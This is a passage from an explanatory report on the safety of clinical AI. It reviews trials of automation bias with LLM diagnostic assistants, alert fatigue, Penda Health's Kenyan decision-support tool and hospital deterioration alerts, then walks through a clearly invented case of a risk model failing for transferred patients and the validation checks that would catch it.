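Language models may make the problem worse, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how doctors respond to such answers. The 44 doctors, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations. For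 the other half, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the flawed cases.

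The doctors could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because the doctors were randomly assigned to the groups, the flawed advice very likely caused the lower scores. The trial does not show how often this happens in practice, because the flawed advice contained serious errors in half of the cases, a higher rate than a real assistant should have, and the doctors had no patient to examine. The trial also had no group of untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but not enough to prevent the lower scores.

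A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points (1.4 to 13.9) higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. Unlike a general warning to be careful, the light gave doctors information about the particular case.

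Other evidence suggests that doctors don't simply copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test could easily miss a few notes in which a doctor had accepted a serious mistake.

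### False alerts and too little time

Staff can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct warning. *Alert fatigue* occurs when people get so many unhelpful alerts that they stop paying attention to them. In the example of 1,000 patients, the sepsis model raised 139 alerts, 24 of them for patients who developed sepsis. If a nurse needs ten minutes to assess each alert, the hospital spends about 23 hours of nursing time, or nearly an hour for each correct alert. Because most of the alerts are false, a nurse who skips an assessment will usually be right, which makes it easier to skip the next one.

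Nurses in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025) described systems that had flagged a bowel movement as an emergency. In *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, 2026), an intensive care nurse in California said that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required staff to assess each alert, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. The hospital's owner, Kaiser Permanente, said it tests and monitors its tools rigorously. The nurses' accounts are individual impressions, and nobody measured how often the alerts were false.

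UC Davis Health in California dropped a chest sensor called BioButton after trying it for about a year alongside its existing monitors and finding no clear advantage. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said the alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems faster themselves.

Checking an assistant's work also takes up time that the assistant is supposed to save. A doctor who checks a one-page summary against all 200 notes behind it has to read the notes anyway. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians at Penda Health, a network of Kenyan clinics, who could choose how much advice an assistant gave them. They asked for only the longest version in 22% of assisted visits in June 2024 and 9% in September, while the one-paragraph version became more popular.

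The timing of advice also matters. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first tried checking a clinician's plan when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check earlier, but the tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to rewrite the code to bring the average wait below three seconds.

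Penda also had to reduce false alarms. Early versions raised too many alerts about details missing from patients' histories, and closing one alert could set off another before the clinician had finished typing. Penda relaxed the threshold for these alerts, accepting that the tool would no longer flag some real gaps.

Staff need a way to tell right advice from wrong advice in the case in front of them. Telling them to trust the software less, or more, does not solve both the problem of accepting wrong advice and the problem of rejecting right advice. If they trust it less, they may reject more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice.

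### What the reviewer can see and do

A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different information. Suppose a sepsis model and a doctor each miss 20% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same patient in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of cases. Now suppose half of each one's misses come from false entries in the record, such as oximeter readings that are too high. Both miss those patients, who make up 10% of cases. Among the other 90%, each misses one in nine independently:

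cases missed by both = 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

The doctor performs as well as before, but both checks miss nearly three times as many patients. A nurse at the bedside is more likely to catch an error than a doctor reading the chart on another floor. Ziad Obermeyer, whose study of the biased cost algorithm appears earlier, told Scientific American that models lack important information that staff can observe, such as how a patient walks or answers questions.

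A reviewer also has to be able to do the task without the assistant. If an assistant writes every summary, junior doctors may get little practice at finding the one important note among 200, and so become worse at noticing when the assistant has missed it. This loss of ability through lack of practice is called *deskilling*.

Evidence from Penda suggests that clinicians can also learn from an assistant. Korom and colleagues found that, among clinicians who could see the software's alerts, the share of visits in which its first assessment raised a serious concern fell from 45% to 35% over the study. These clinicians had apparently learned to avoid some problems before receiving an alert. But the study lasted 11 weeks, and the alerts were on throughout. To detect deskilling, researchers would have to switch the assistant off after months or years of use and test clinicians without it.

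### The Kenyan clinics

Penda runs 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe independently but are not doctors. In 2024 they could click a button in the electronic record to get advice from GPT-4o about the current patient. In 2025 Penda replaced this tool with one that runs in the background. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can leave their plan unchanged.

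#### 1,469 visits from 2024

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the first tool. The panel compared the clinician's first notes, the assistant's answer and the final notes.

Fifty answers (3.4%) contained hallucinations, under a broad definition that included misread measurements. One answer expanded "FGC", short for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". Another flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal in Nairobi, where the air is thinner because the city lies about 1,800 metres above sea level. Penda had not trained the model on data from Kenyan patients, and the model had probably learned the normal range from text about people at lower altitudes.

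Unlike in the oximeter error described earlier, the reading in the altitude error, 95%, was correct, but the model applied the wrong standard to it. A clinician who sees healthy people with that reading every day can easily dismiss the warning. A clinician new to the area might give the patient oxygen or a referral that she does not need.

The panel judged 115 answers (7.8%) potentially harmful, most often because they recommended an unsuitable drug or left out an important possible diagnosis. It rated 37 of these as major concerns and 78 as minor. The harmful advice was reflected in the final notes of 67 visits, with clinicians appearing to follow it fully in 25 and partly in 42. Follow-up found no resulting adverse outcomes, which is reassuring, but 67 is a small number. When an event has not occurred in *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* with 95% confidence,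 which here is 3/67, or about 4%.

Clinicians seemed worse at using good advice.

| | Visits | Reflected in the final notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant gave potentially harmful advice** | 115 | Harmful advice followed, fully or partly, in 67 (58%) |
| **Clinician's first notes contained a risk** | 547 | Risk removed, fully or partly, in 118 (22%) |

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, they found many in which the assistant had endorsed or failed to correct a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "follows" such advice by keeping the original plan, while following helpful advice requires changing it. The 58% may therefore reflect inertia as much as automation bias. Endorsing a mistake is still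 dangerous, because the clinician may take it as confirmation. The ratings were also partly subjective, and a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

The clinicians reported few problems. Obong'o and colleagues found that they rated about 31% of the same tool's answers between February and October 2024, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. The panel of physicians reviewed only the longest type of answer, so its results are not directly comparable with the clinicians' ratings. But a hospital that judged an assistant's safety by users' ratings could miss most of the harmful answers.

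#### Getting clinicians to respond

Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, studied the second tool in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. About half of the clinicians could see its alerts. For the others, the software recorded the alerts without showing them.

During the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left the flagged problems uncorrected almost as often as those who could not see them. Penda's staff examined the alerts and found them generally sound. They then arranged coaching, chose respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, and told each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. After these changes, clinicians left red alerts unresolved substantially less often.

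Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The raters worked from the notes, so better documentation may explain some of the improvement. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

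#### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of whether the second tool improved the health of Penda's patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

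| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| **Treatment failures** | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| **Hospitalised or died** | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.08, which slightly favours care without the assistant. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which favours the assistant. Neither result is statistically significant.

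They probably differ in direction because the trial randomised clinicians, some of whom saw far more patients than others. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for instance because their patients are sicker, this imbalance distorts the totals. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

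| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic A, healthier patients** | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| **Clinic B, sicker patients** | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| **Both clinics** | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The assistant reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but it looks worse overall because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. This is Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted analysis is a better guide to the assistant's effect because it allowed for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the assistant. But the confidence interval still includes no effect and a slight increase in failures. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range at 13 fewer to 1 more failures per 1,000 patients.

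The trial was too small to rule out rare harm. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. For hospitalisation or death, the adjusted odds ratio was also 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so the assistant could have cut those odds by more than two-thirds or nearly doubled them. Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the assistant, but by the same 3/*n* rule, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as 3/4,693, or about one patient in 1,560. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so harm at that rate would affect a patient every day or two. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

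Clinicians with the assistant wrote better notes. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The groups did not differ measurably in how often they prescribed antibiotics correctly.

The physicians on the trial's expert panel also examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised a red alert. They rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe in 918 cases and as unsafe to some degree in 42. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases. The panel thought the clinicians' decision whether to follow it was justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Clinicians in these clinics ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

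These results apply to outpatients, and the trial excluded people who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral. Only 1.5% of the patients were over 55, so the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia would be unusual among them. She takes several drugs, her condition can change within hours, and her stay is long enough for a mistake to pass from one summary to the next. Advice that rarely hurts a young adult with a cough could be more dangerous for her, although she might also benefit more from a timely warning.

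### Evidence from hospitals

#### Fewer deaths after a new alert system

Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that estimates a patient's risk of serious decline. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, explains that the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 variables. When the score passes 60, the software alerts a rapid response team on their phones, and they go to the bedside. To limit alert fatigue, it sends no alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

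Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. The share of stays in which the team saw the patient rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, which suggests that the teams used their own judgement about whom to move. The system also avoids several weaknesses of ordinary review by alerting people who have the time and training to respond and who examine the patient themselves.

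A before-and-after study can show that deaths fell, but it has trouble showing why. The raw figures imply that the odds of death fell by 24%:

(0.186 / 0.814) ÷ (0.231 / 0.769) ≈ 0.76

After adjustment for patients' risk, the reduction was 18%. Part of the raw improvement probably came from treating patients who were less ill, and the adjustment may have missed other differences. The hospitals had also trained staff and made them more aware of deterioration. The researchers credit the combination of measures, and one of them told Rutgers Health, in *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, that the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm". Pennic therefore overstates the result in claiming that the study "proved" the alerts reduced deaths.

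Researchers can better estimate an alert's effect by comparing patients who score just above the alert threshold with those just below. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only one sets off the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design to study the same index on four general medicine units of one hospital. Its main outcome was how often patients needed an escalation of care, such as a transfer to intensive care.

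Sepsis alerts were also linked to better outcomes in London. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that patients flagged by an alert had a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths and were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Similar results from two health systems are more convincing than results from one, but a large trial that randomly assigned wards or hospitals would provide stronger evidence.

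#### The Nevada sepsis alert

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, has described an error that staff stopped. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluids. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. According to Scientific American, the charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard them and stepped in.

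The published accounts differ on how the doctor then treated the patient. Perrone reported in 2025 that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. Scientific American reported in 2026 that the doctor ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not discuss the case. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the developer and the technology as unknown, and dates the event by the article's publication because no one has given the actual date.

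The alert itself may have been correct, since the woman could have had sepsis. The danger came from a protocol that required the same treatment for every patient the alert flagged. Hart could object because he had seen the catheter, but a less confident nurse might have obeyed the charge nurse.

One case like this can show that a failure is possible and how it develops, but not how often it happens. It is also the kind of case people are most likely to hear about, because staff noticed the error and could report it. If Hart had missed the catheter and the woman had died, the hospital might have recorded a death from sepsis.

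### Does assistance prevent more harm than it causes?

The argument in favour of assistants is that clinicians also make mistakes when working without one. In the 2024 Kenyan review, the panel found a safety concern in the clinicians' first notes in 37% of visits, and rated it severe or life-threatening in 9%. The assistant helped to remove a risk in 118 visits. Its harmful advice was reflected in the notes of 67, though in some of those the clinician had made the mistake first. The studies of the second tool found fewer errors and better notes. The trial's best estimate was a 23% reduction in the odds of treatment failure.

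Doctors seem to benefit as well. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, in which access to a model raised diagnostic scores from 42.6% to 71.4% (an adjusted gain of 27.5 points). The doctors took no longer per case. If the estimated 28-point drop is right, the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial would have scored about 57% on the flawed cases, which is still higher than the 42.6% for doctors without a model. The trials had different participants and perhaps different cases, so this comparison only suggests that an assistant with some serious errors may still be better than none. Most of these studies used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

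On this view, a hospital that waits for a flawless assistant also puts patients at risk, because they continue to suffer mistakes that a flawed assistant would have caught. The argument is strong, and it is probably right for outpatient care like Penda's. It is weaker for hospitals, because no trial described here has shown that a language-model assistant improves hospital patients' health, and the evidence for fewer deaths comes from observational studies of prediction models.

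The Kenyan figures even suggest that clinicians should have deferred to the assistant more. In 362 of the 2024 visits, they kept to a potentially harmful plan although the assistant had given helpful guidance. In 48, they did not follow its harmful advice. If they had accepted all its advice, they might have avoided up to 362 risks but added 48. The two groups of errors may differ in severity, but the difference in number is large.

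That calculation holds only while the assistant's errors are rare and scattered. A fault in the training data or the installation can produce the same wrong advice for every patient of a certain kind, as the altitude error could have done for anyone in Nairobi with an oxygen saturation of 95%. Clinicians who had learned to accept all of the assistant's advice would then give unnecessary treatment to many healthy people.

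## What would a complete failure look like, step by step?

The hospital, patient, software and numbers in this example are invented. Published studies make most of the steps plausible, but no study described here followed one case through all of them.

A hospital admits 20,000 patients a year, and 1,000 of them deteriorate, meaning they have a cardiac arrest, need unplanned intensive care or die. This 5% rate is realistic because it falls within the 3–9% range given in *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration*. A prediction model recalculates each patient's risk every hour from age, vital signs and laboratory results.

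Of the 20,000 patients, 2,000 are transfers whose earlier results are stored in another hospital's system, and 160 of them (8%) deteriorate. This higher rate is also plausible, because *High-risk diagnosis combinations in patients undergoing interhospital transfer* reports that non-urgent transfers have up to three times the mortality of other patients.

When a result is missing, the software enters a normal value. The developer tested the model only on complete records and reported a sensitivity of 65%. Among transferred patients, the sensitivity is 35%.

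| | Other patients | Transfers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Admitted** | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| **Deteriorate** | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |
| **Flagged by the model** | 546 (65%) | 56 (35%) | 602 (60.2%) |
| **Missed** | 294 | 104 | 398 |

At 65% sensitivity, the model would have missed 56 of the deteriorating transfers. It misses 104, which is 48 more. The overall figure hides most of this, because transfers make up only 16% of the patients who deteriorate:

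0.84 × 65% + 0.16 × 35% = 60.2%

No study described here measured a fall in sensitivity from 65% to 35%, but Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) found a gap of similar size in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*. They predicted one-year outcomes for older patients with heart and circulation problems. For death, the AUROC was 0.849 among patients who got most of their care within one record system and 0.743 among those whose care was more scattered. If the scores follow bell curves and specificity is 88%, those AUROCs correspond to sensitivities of about 61% and 40%.

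### Before the first score

A 66-year-old man with an infected gallbladder arrives by ambulance from a small hospital that cannot operate on him. Blood tests there showed high lactate, a low platelet count and high creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail.

His records, including these results, should have been transferred to the new hospital's EHR, but the ambulance crew hands them over on paper. *Enhancing Electronic Availability of Hospital Records Following Interhospital Transfer From Emergency Departments* (Jordano, Fausone and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at a veterans' hospital in Nashville. Staff uploaded outside records for only 13 of 32 transfers, a median of 33 days later. The hospital then had its transfer coordinators request records electronically before patients travelled. The median delay fell to zero, but half of the transfers still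 had no uploaded records. Even a prompt upload might not have helped the man, because the Nashville records were scans, which a model that reads laboratory fields cannot use.

His new doctor reads the paper copy and reasonably decides not to repeat the tests before morning, which leaves the laboratory fields blank.

The software should have treated his missing results as unknown. Instead it enters normal values, a choice that a careful developer could defend. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested a Korean early-warning model that fills each blank with the patient's last known value or, if there is none, a normal one. Lactate was missing for 83% of the patients who stayed well and only 7% of those who deteriorated, so a blank usually meant that nobody was worried. The model's AUROC was 0.918 with normal values and 0.883 when the researchers filled the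 blanks with values close to the average of the measured ones.

For a transferred patient, however, a blank may mean that another laboratory ran the test. Groenwold (2020) warns in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* that a model that learns from missing data works only while the reasons for the gaps stay the same. Duke University Hospital used a separate category for missing tests in the early-warning score described in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*. Such a category would not solve this problem unless the model could also distinguish "not tested" from "tested elsewhere".

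Suppose the man's age and vital signs add up to −3.2 in a logistic regression. His real lactate would add 0.8, his creatinine 0.6 and his platelets 0.3, while normal values add nothing.

- **With his real results:** −3.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = −1.5, a risk of 18%
- **With normal values:** −3.2, a risk of 4%

The hospital's alert threshold is 10%, so the software sends no alert.

The developer's test should have revealed the problem before any hospital bought the model, but it left out the patients for whom the model works worst. Tóth, Meytlis and colleagues (2020), in *Let Sleeping Patients Lie, avoiding unnecessary overnight vitals monitoring*, filled in what missing data they could and likewise discarded the records that were still incomplete.

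Incomplete records may come from sicker patients. *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) examined the charts of 200 surgical patients at a British hospital. Of the incomplete sets of observations, 15.1% contained a value that should have led to an alert, compared with 7.6% of the complete sets. Adding the transfers to the developer's test would have lowered the reported sensitivity only to about 60%. The developer would have had to report transfers separately to find the 35% sensitivity among them.

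### One score on three screens

The man reaches the ward at 10 pm, and a nurse takes his first observations. The hospital uses the model's score to set how often nurses check a patient, to rank patients on the doctors' review list, and to supply a line in the handover summary.

British hospitals already use a score called NEWS2, which staff calculate from vital signs, to decide how often to check a patient. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets the minimum at every 12 hours for a score of 0, every 4–6 hours for 1–4, and every hour for 5 or more. The invented hospital uses its model's score in the same way, so staff check the man every six hours because his score is low. If a patient starts to deteriorate at a random moment, the average wait for the next check is half the interval, which is three hours for him and 30 minutes for a patient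 on hourly checks.

The hourly recalculation should have corrected a wrong score during the night. But the low score has led to fewer measurements, so the software has no new ones that could raise the score and reuses those from 10 pm.

Checking low-risk patients less often can be safe. Scaletta, a hospital doctor in Denver, summarises a randomised trial in which an algorithm helped doctors choose patients who could skip night-time checks. About 5% of patients in each group needed a transfer to intensive care. Tóth and colleagues' model could have spared patients these checks on about half of all nights, and it wrongly classed 2 in 10,000 patient-nights as stable. These results are reassuring about algorithms that choose the right patients, but the invented hospital's model does not do so for transfers.

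The review list and the handover summary are assumptions about how a hospital might connect its software, and no study described here tested them. The list puts the man near the bottom, so the night doctor does not get to him. In the summary, a language-model assistant turns "4%" into "low risk" and does not mention the missing results. That wording, at least, is realistic, because the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) labels a total of 0–4 "low".

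The night nurse should have been an independent check. She sees a six-hour interval on the observation screen, a low place on the review list and "low risk" in the summary. These agree because they all depend on one score, but nothing on the screens shows this. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, people were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports came from one primary source as when they came from independent sources, even when they had just said that independent sources were more believable. The participants were not nurses at work, and a nurse who knew how the hospital had set up its software might be more sceptical, though automation bias would reduce her scepticism.

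The hospital's own numbers show how misleading the agreement is. If the model's specificity is 88%, about 2% of unflagged patients who are not transfers deteriorate (294 of roughly 15,400), compared with about 6% of unflagged transfers (104 of roughly 1,720). A low score therefore lowers a transfer's risk only from 8% to 6%.

Now suppose the nurse treats the screens as three independent tests, each as accurate as the developer reported, and thinks of the man as an ordinary patient. Three low results would then multiply the odds of deterioration by 0.35/0.88 three times:

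(840 / 17,160) × (0.35 / 0.88)³ ≈ 0.003

She would put his risk at about 0.3%. The real figure for an unflagged transfer is about 20 times as high.

### Found at four in the morning

The man's blood pressure starts to fall at 11 pm. Hourly checks would have found this by midnight, but his next check is at 4 am. By then he is confused and in septic shock. He goes to intensive care, survives, and needs dialysis because his kidneys have failed.

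*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that warning signs are often present about 24 hours before a patient dies or moves to intensive care, but sometimes go unnoticed. So there is often time to act, though this does not show how much harm each hour of delay causes.

A nurse on an ordinary round could still have noticed that he was not stable. Tóth and colleagues examined the 132 patient-nights their model wrongly classed as stable in one test. In 86, the patient was breathing more than 20 times a minute, and they think a quick look during a round, or a wearable monitor, could identify most such patients. In the example, the nurse looks in at 2 am, sees a man lying quietly in a dark room, and moves on to patients the software has marked as high risk.

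### The case review and the next training set

Two weeks later, a committee reviews the case and misses the fault. The record shows a patient with a serious infection, low risk scores and checks at the required times. The results from the first hospital are still not in the EHR, which fits the 33-day median in Nashville. Transferred patients often do badly, so the outcome surprises nobody and the committee blames the illness. A reviewer who found the paper copy and recalculated the score would have got 18%. The failed review is also an assumption, since no study described here measured how often reviews go wrong this way.

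The man's record can then be used to train the next version of the model. It could help correct the model's error, because it shows a patient with apparently normal results who became very ill. But the model cannot learn to treat transferred patients differently if none of its inputs identify them. If the developer again drops incomplete records, the model will not learn from his case at all.

Retraining can also make an error worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a type of patient, so doctors withhold a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. The patients die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance.

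The man's case is different, because his recorded outcome contradicts the prediction. The danger is greater when a patient's deterioration is never recorded. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) warn in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that if a model's training labels count untested patients as healthy, the model may underestimate the risk for similar patients, who then get fewer tests.

Suppose the next version's label for deterioration requires a blood test, and 26 of the 104 missed transfers never have one. The new data would include 134 deteriorating transfers instead of 160. The old model flagged 56 of them, so its measured sensitivity among transfers would rise from 35% to 42% (56/134), even though it caught no more patients.

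A developer who looked only at the AUROC might not notice the harm either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or improves. In the paper's main example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with a good outlook, although those with fast-growing tumours would benefit more. The invented hospital in this section does the opposite and gives extra attention to patients with high scores. Under the paper's simplified assumptions, withdrawing care from low-scoring patients who need it would lower the AUROC, so a test with complete labels could reveal the harm, but the 26 missing labels make that less likely.

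### Missed alerts, delays and injuries

A *missed alert* means a patient deteriorated without the model flagging them. A *delay in care* means treatment started later than it would have with an alert. An *injury* is harm that earlier treatment would have prevented. All three happened to the man, but many missed alerts would not lead to injury, because a nurse might notice the problem anyway or the delay might do no harm.

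The number of injuries among the 48 extra misses depends on what happens around the software:

injuries = missed alerts × share that staff would have acted on × share that rounds do not catch × share of delays that cause injury

Suppose staff would have acted promptly on every alert, and one delay in four causes an injury. The second figure is a guess with no study behind it. Changing only how many of the extra misses ordinary rounds catch in time gives these yearly totals:

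| Caught by ordinary rounds | Extra missed alerts | Delays in care | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 48 | 48 | 12 |
| **Half** | 48 | 24 | 6 |
| **Nine in ten** | 48 | about 5 | about 1 |

The same faulty model could therefore injure twelve patients a year or one. If staff would have acted on only half of the alerts, the fault would cause half as many delays and injuries, since the other patients would have waited anyway.

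The model misses 48 more transfers than it would if it worked as advertised. If nurses keep to their usual rounds, a missed alert need not leave a patient worse off than having no model at all. But this hospital also observes patients with low scores less often, so the patients in all 104 missed transfers may get less attention than they would have without the software. Longer gaps between observations also give nurses fewer chances to notice a patient getting worse, so rounds are less likely to catch even half of the extra misses.

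## What checks before installation would catch it?

The invented hospital's software filled in normal blood results for patients whose tests were in another hospital's system, so its risk estimates for many transferred patients were too low. Staff could find that fault with a list and a few old records. Other faults appear only in months of live data, and some only when nurses and doctors start using the system. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks.

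### Where each input comes from

Staff first list every input the model uses. For each, they record which system supplies it, in what units, when it reaches the live record, and what the software does if it is missing. In the invented hospital, the entry for lactate might be "own laboratory only; about an hour after the sample; if missing, enter a normal value". A doctor who treats transferred patients could see from that entry, without running the model, that the software might enter a normal value for a patient whose high lactate was measured at another hospital.

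When data arrives matters as much as where it comes from. Ötles and colleagues traced the mismatches in Michigan's infection model to errors in the software that gathered live data, and to entries that staff added or changed later. A hospital can avoid many of those errors by using the same code to prepare data for testing and for live use. But the code can't supply a pulse reading that a nurse hasn't entered yet, so the hospital has to test the model without that reading.

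If the assistant uses a language model, staff need to find out which notes the software passes to the model. A doctor who knew that a summary drew on only 12 of 200 notes would read it differently.

Tracing can find wrong units, unused fields, leaked answers and unsafe default values. It can't find a wrong value that arrives in the right field on time, such as a falsely high oxygen reading. A hospital also can't trace inputs that the vendor keeps secret. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) advises hospitals to prefer vendors that disclose known limitations and point out updates that could affect safety.

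### Local validation

*Local validation* means running the model on the hospital's own past patients and comparing its scores with what happened to them. Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, so a vendor's results from elsewhere are a weak guide. The hospital should also break its results down by patient group and by what was missing from the record. The invented hospital's 1,000 deteriorating patients might divide like this:

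| Deteriorating patients flagged | Blood results in the record | No blood results |
|---|---|---|
| **Transfers** | 36 of 60 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| **Other patients** | 528 of 800 (66%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The model works almost as well for transferred patients as for others when it has their blood results. The hospital therefore needs to get those results into the record, or stop the software from estimating them, but it doesn't need a separate model for transfers. Breaking down the model's performance by transfer status alone would have shown that transferred patients were at risk, but not that missing blood results were the reason.

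Staff should decide what counts as a pass before they see the results, or they may talk themselves into accepting poor results. *RISED* (2026) proposes default thresholds for such tests, with confidence intervals and a formal decision rule.

To check a language-model assistant, clinicians grade the output it produces from the hospital's own records against written criteria. Stanford found that its chart assistant, ChatEHR, averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.6 inaccuracies per summary over 18 months of use, according to Halamka and Cerrato in *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?* Grading has to continue as the product changes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system in which engineers fix a problem and then measure the effect in a new controlled experiment.

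Late entries can hide a fault from local validation. If staff enter a transferred patient's old results a month after he arrives, with the original dates, the model will do better in the test than on the ward, where it would not yet have those results. The test also misses any fault in the label, such as the use of cost as a proxy for need, because it scores the model against that same label.

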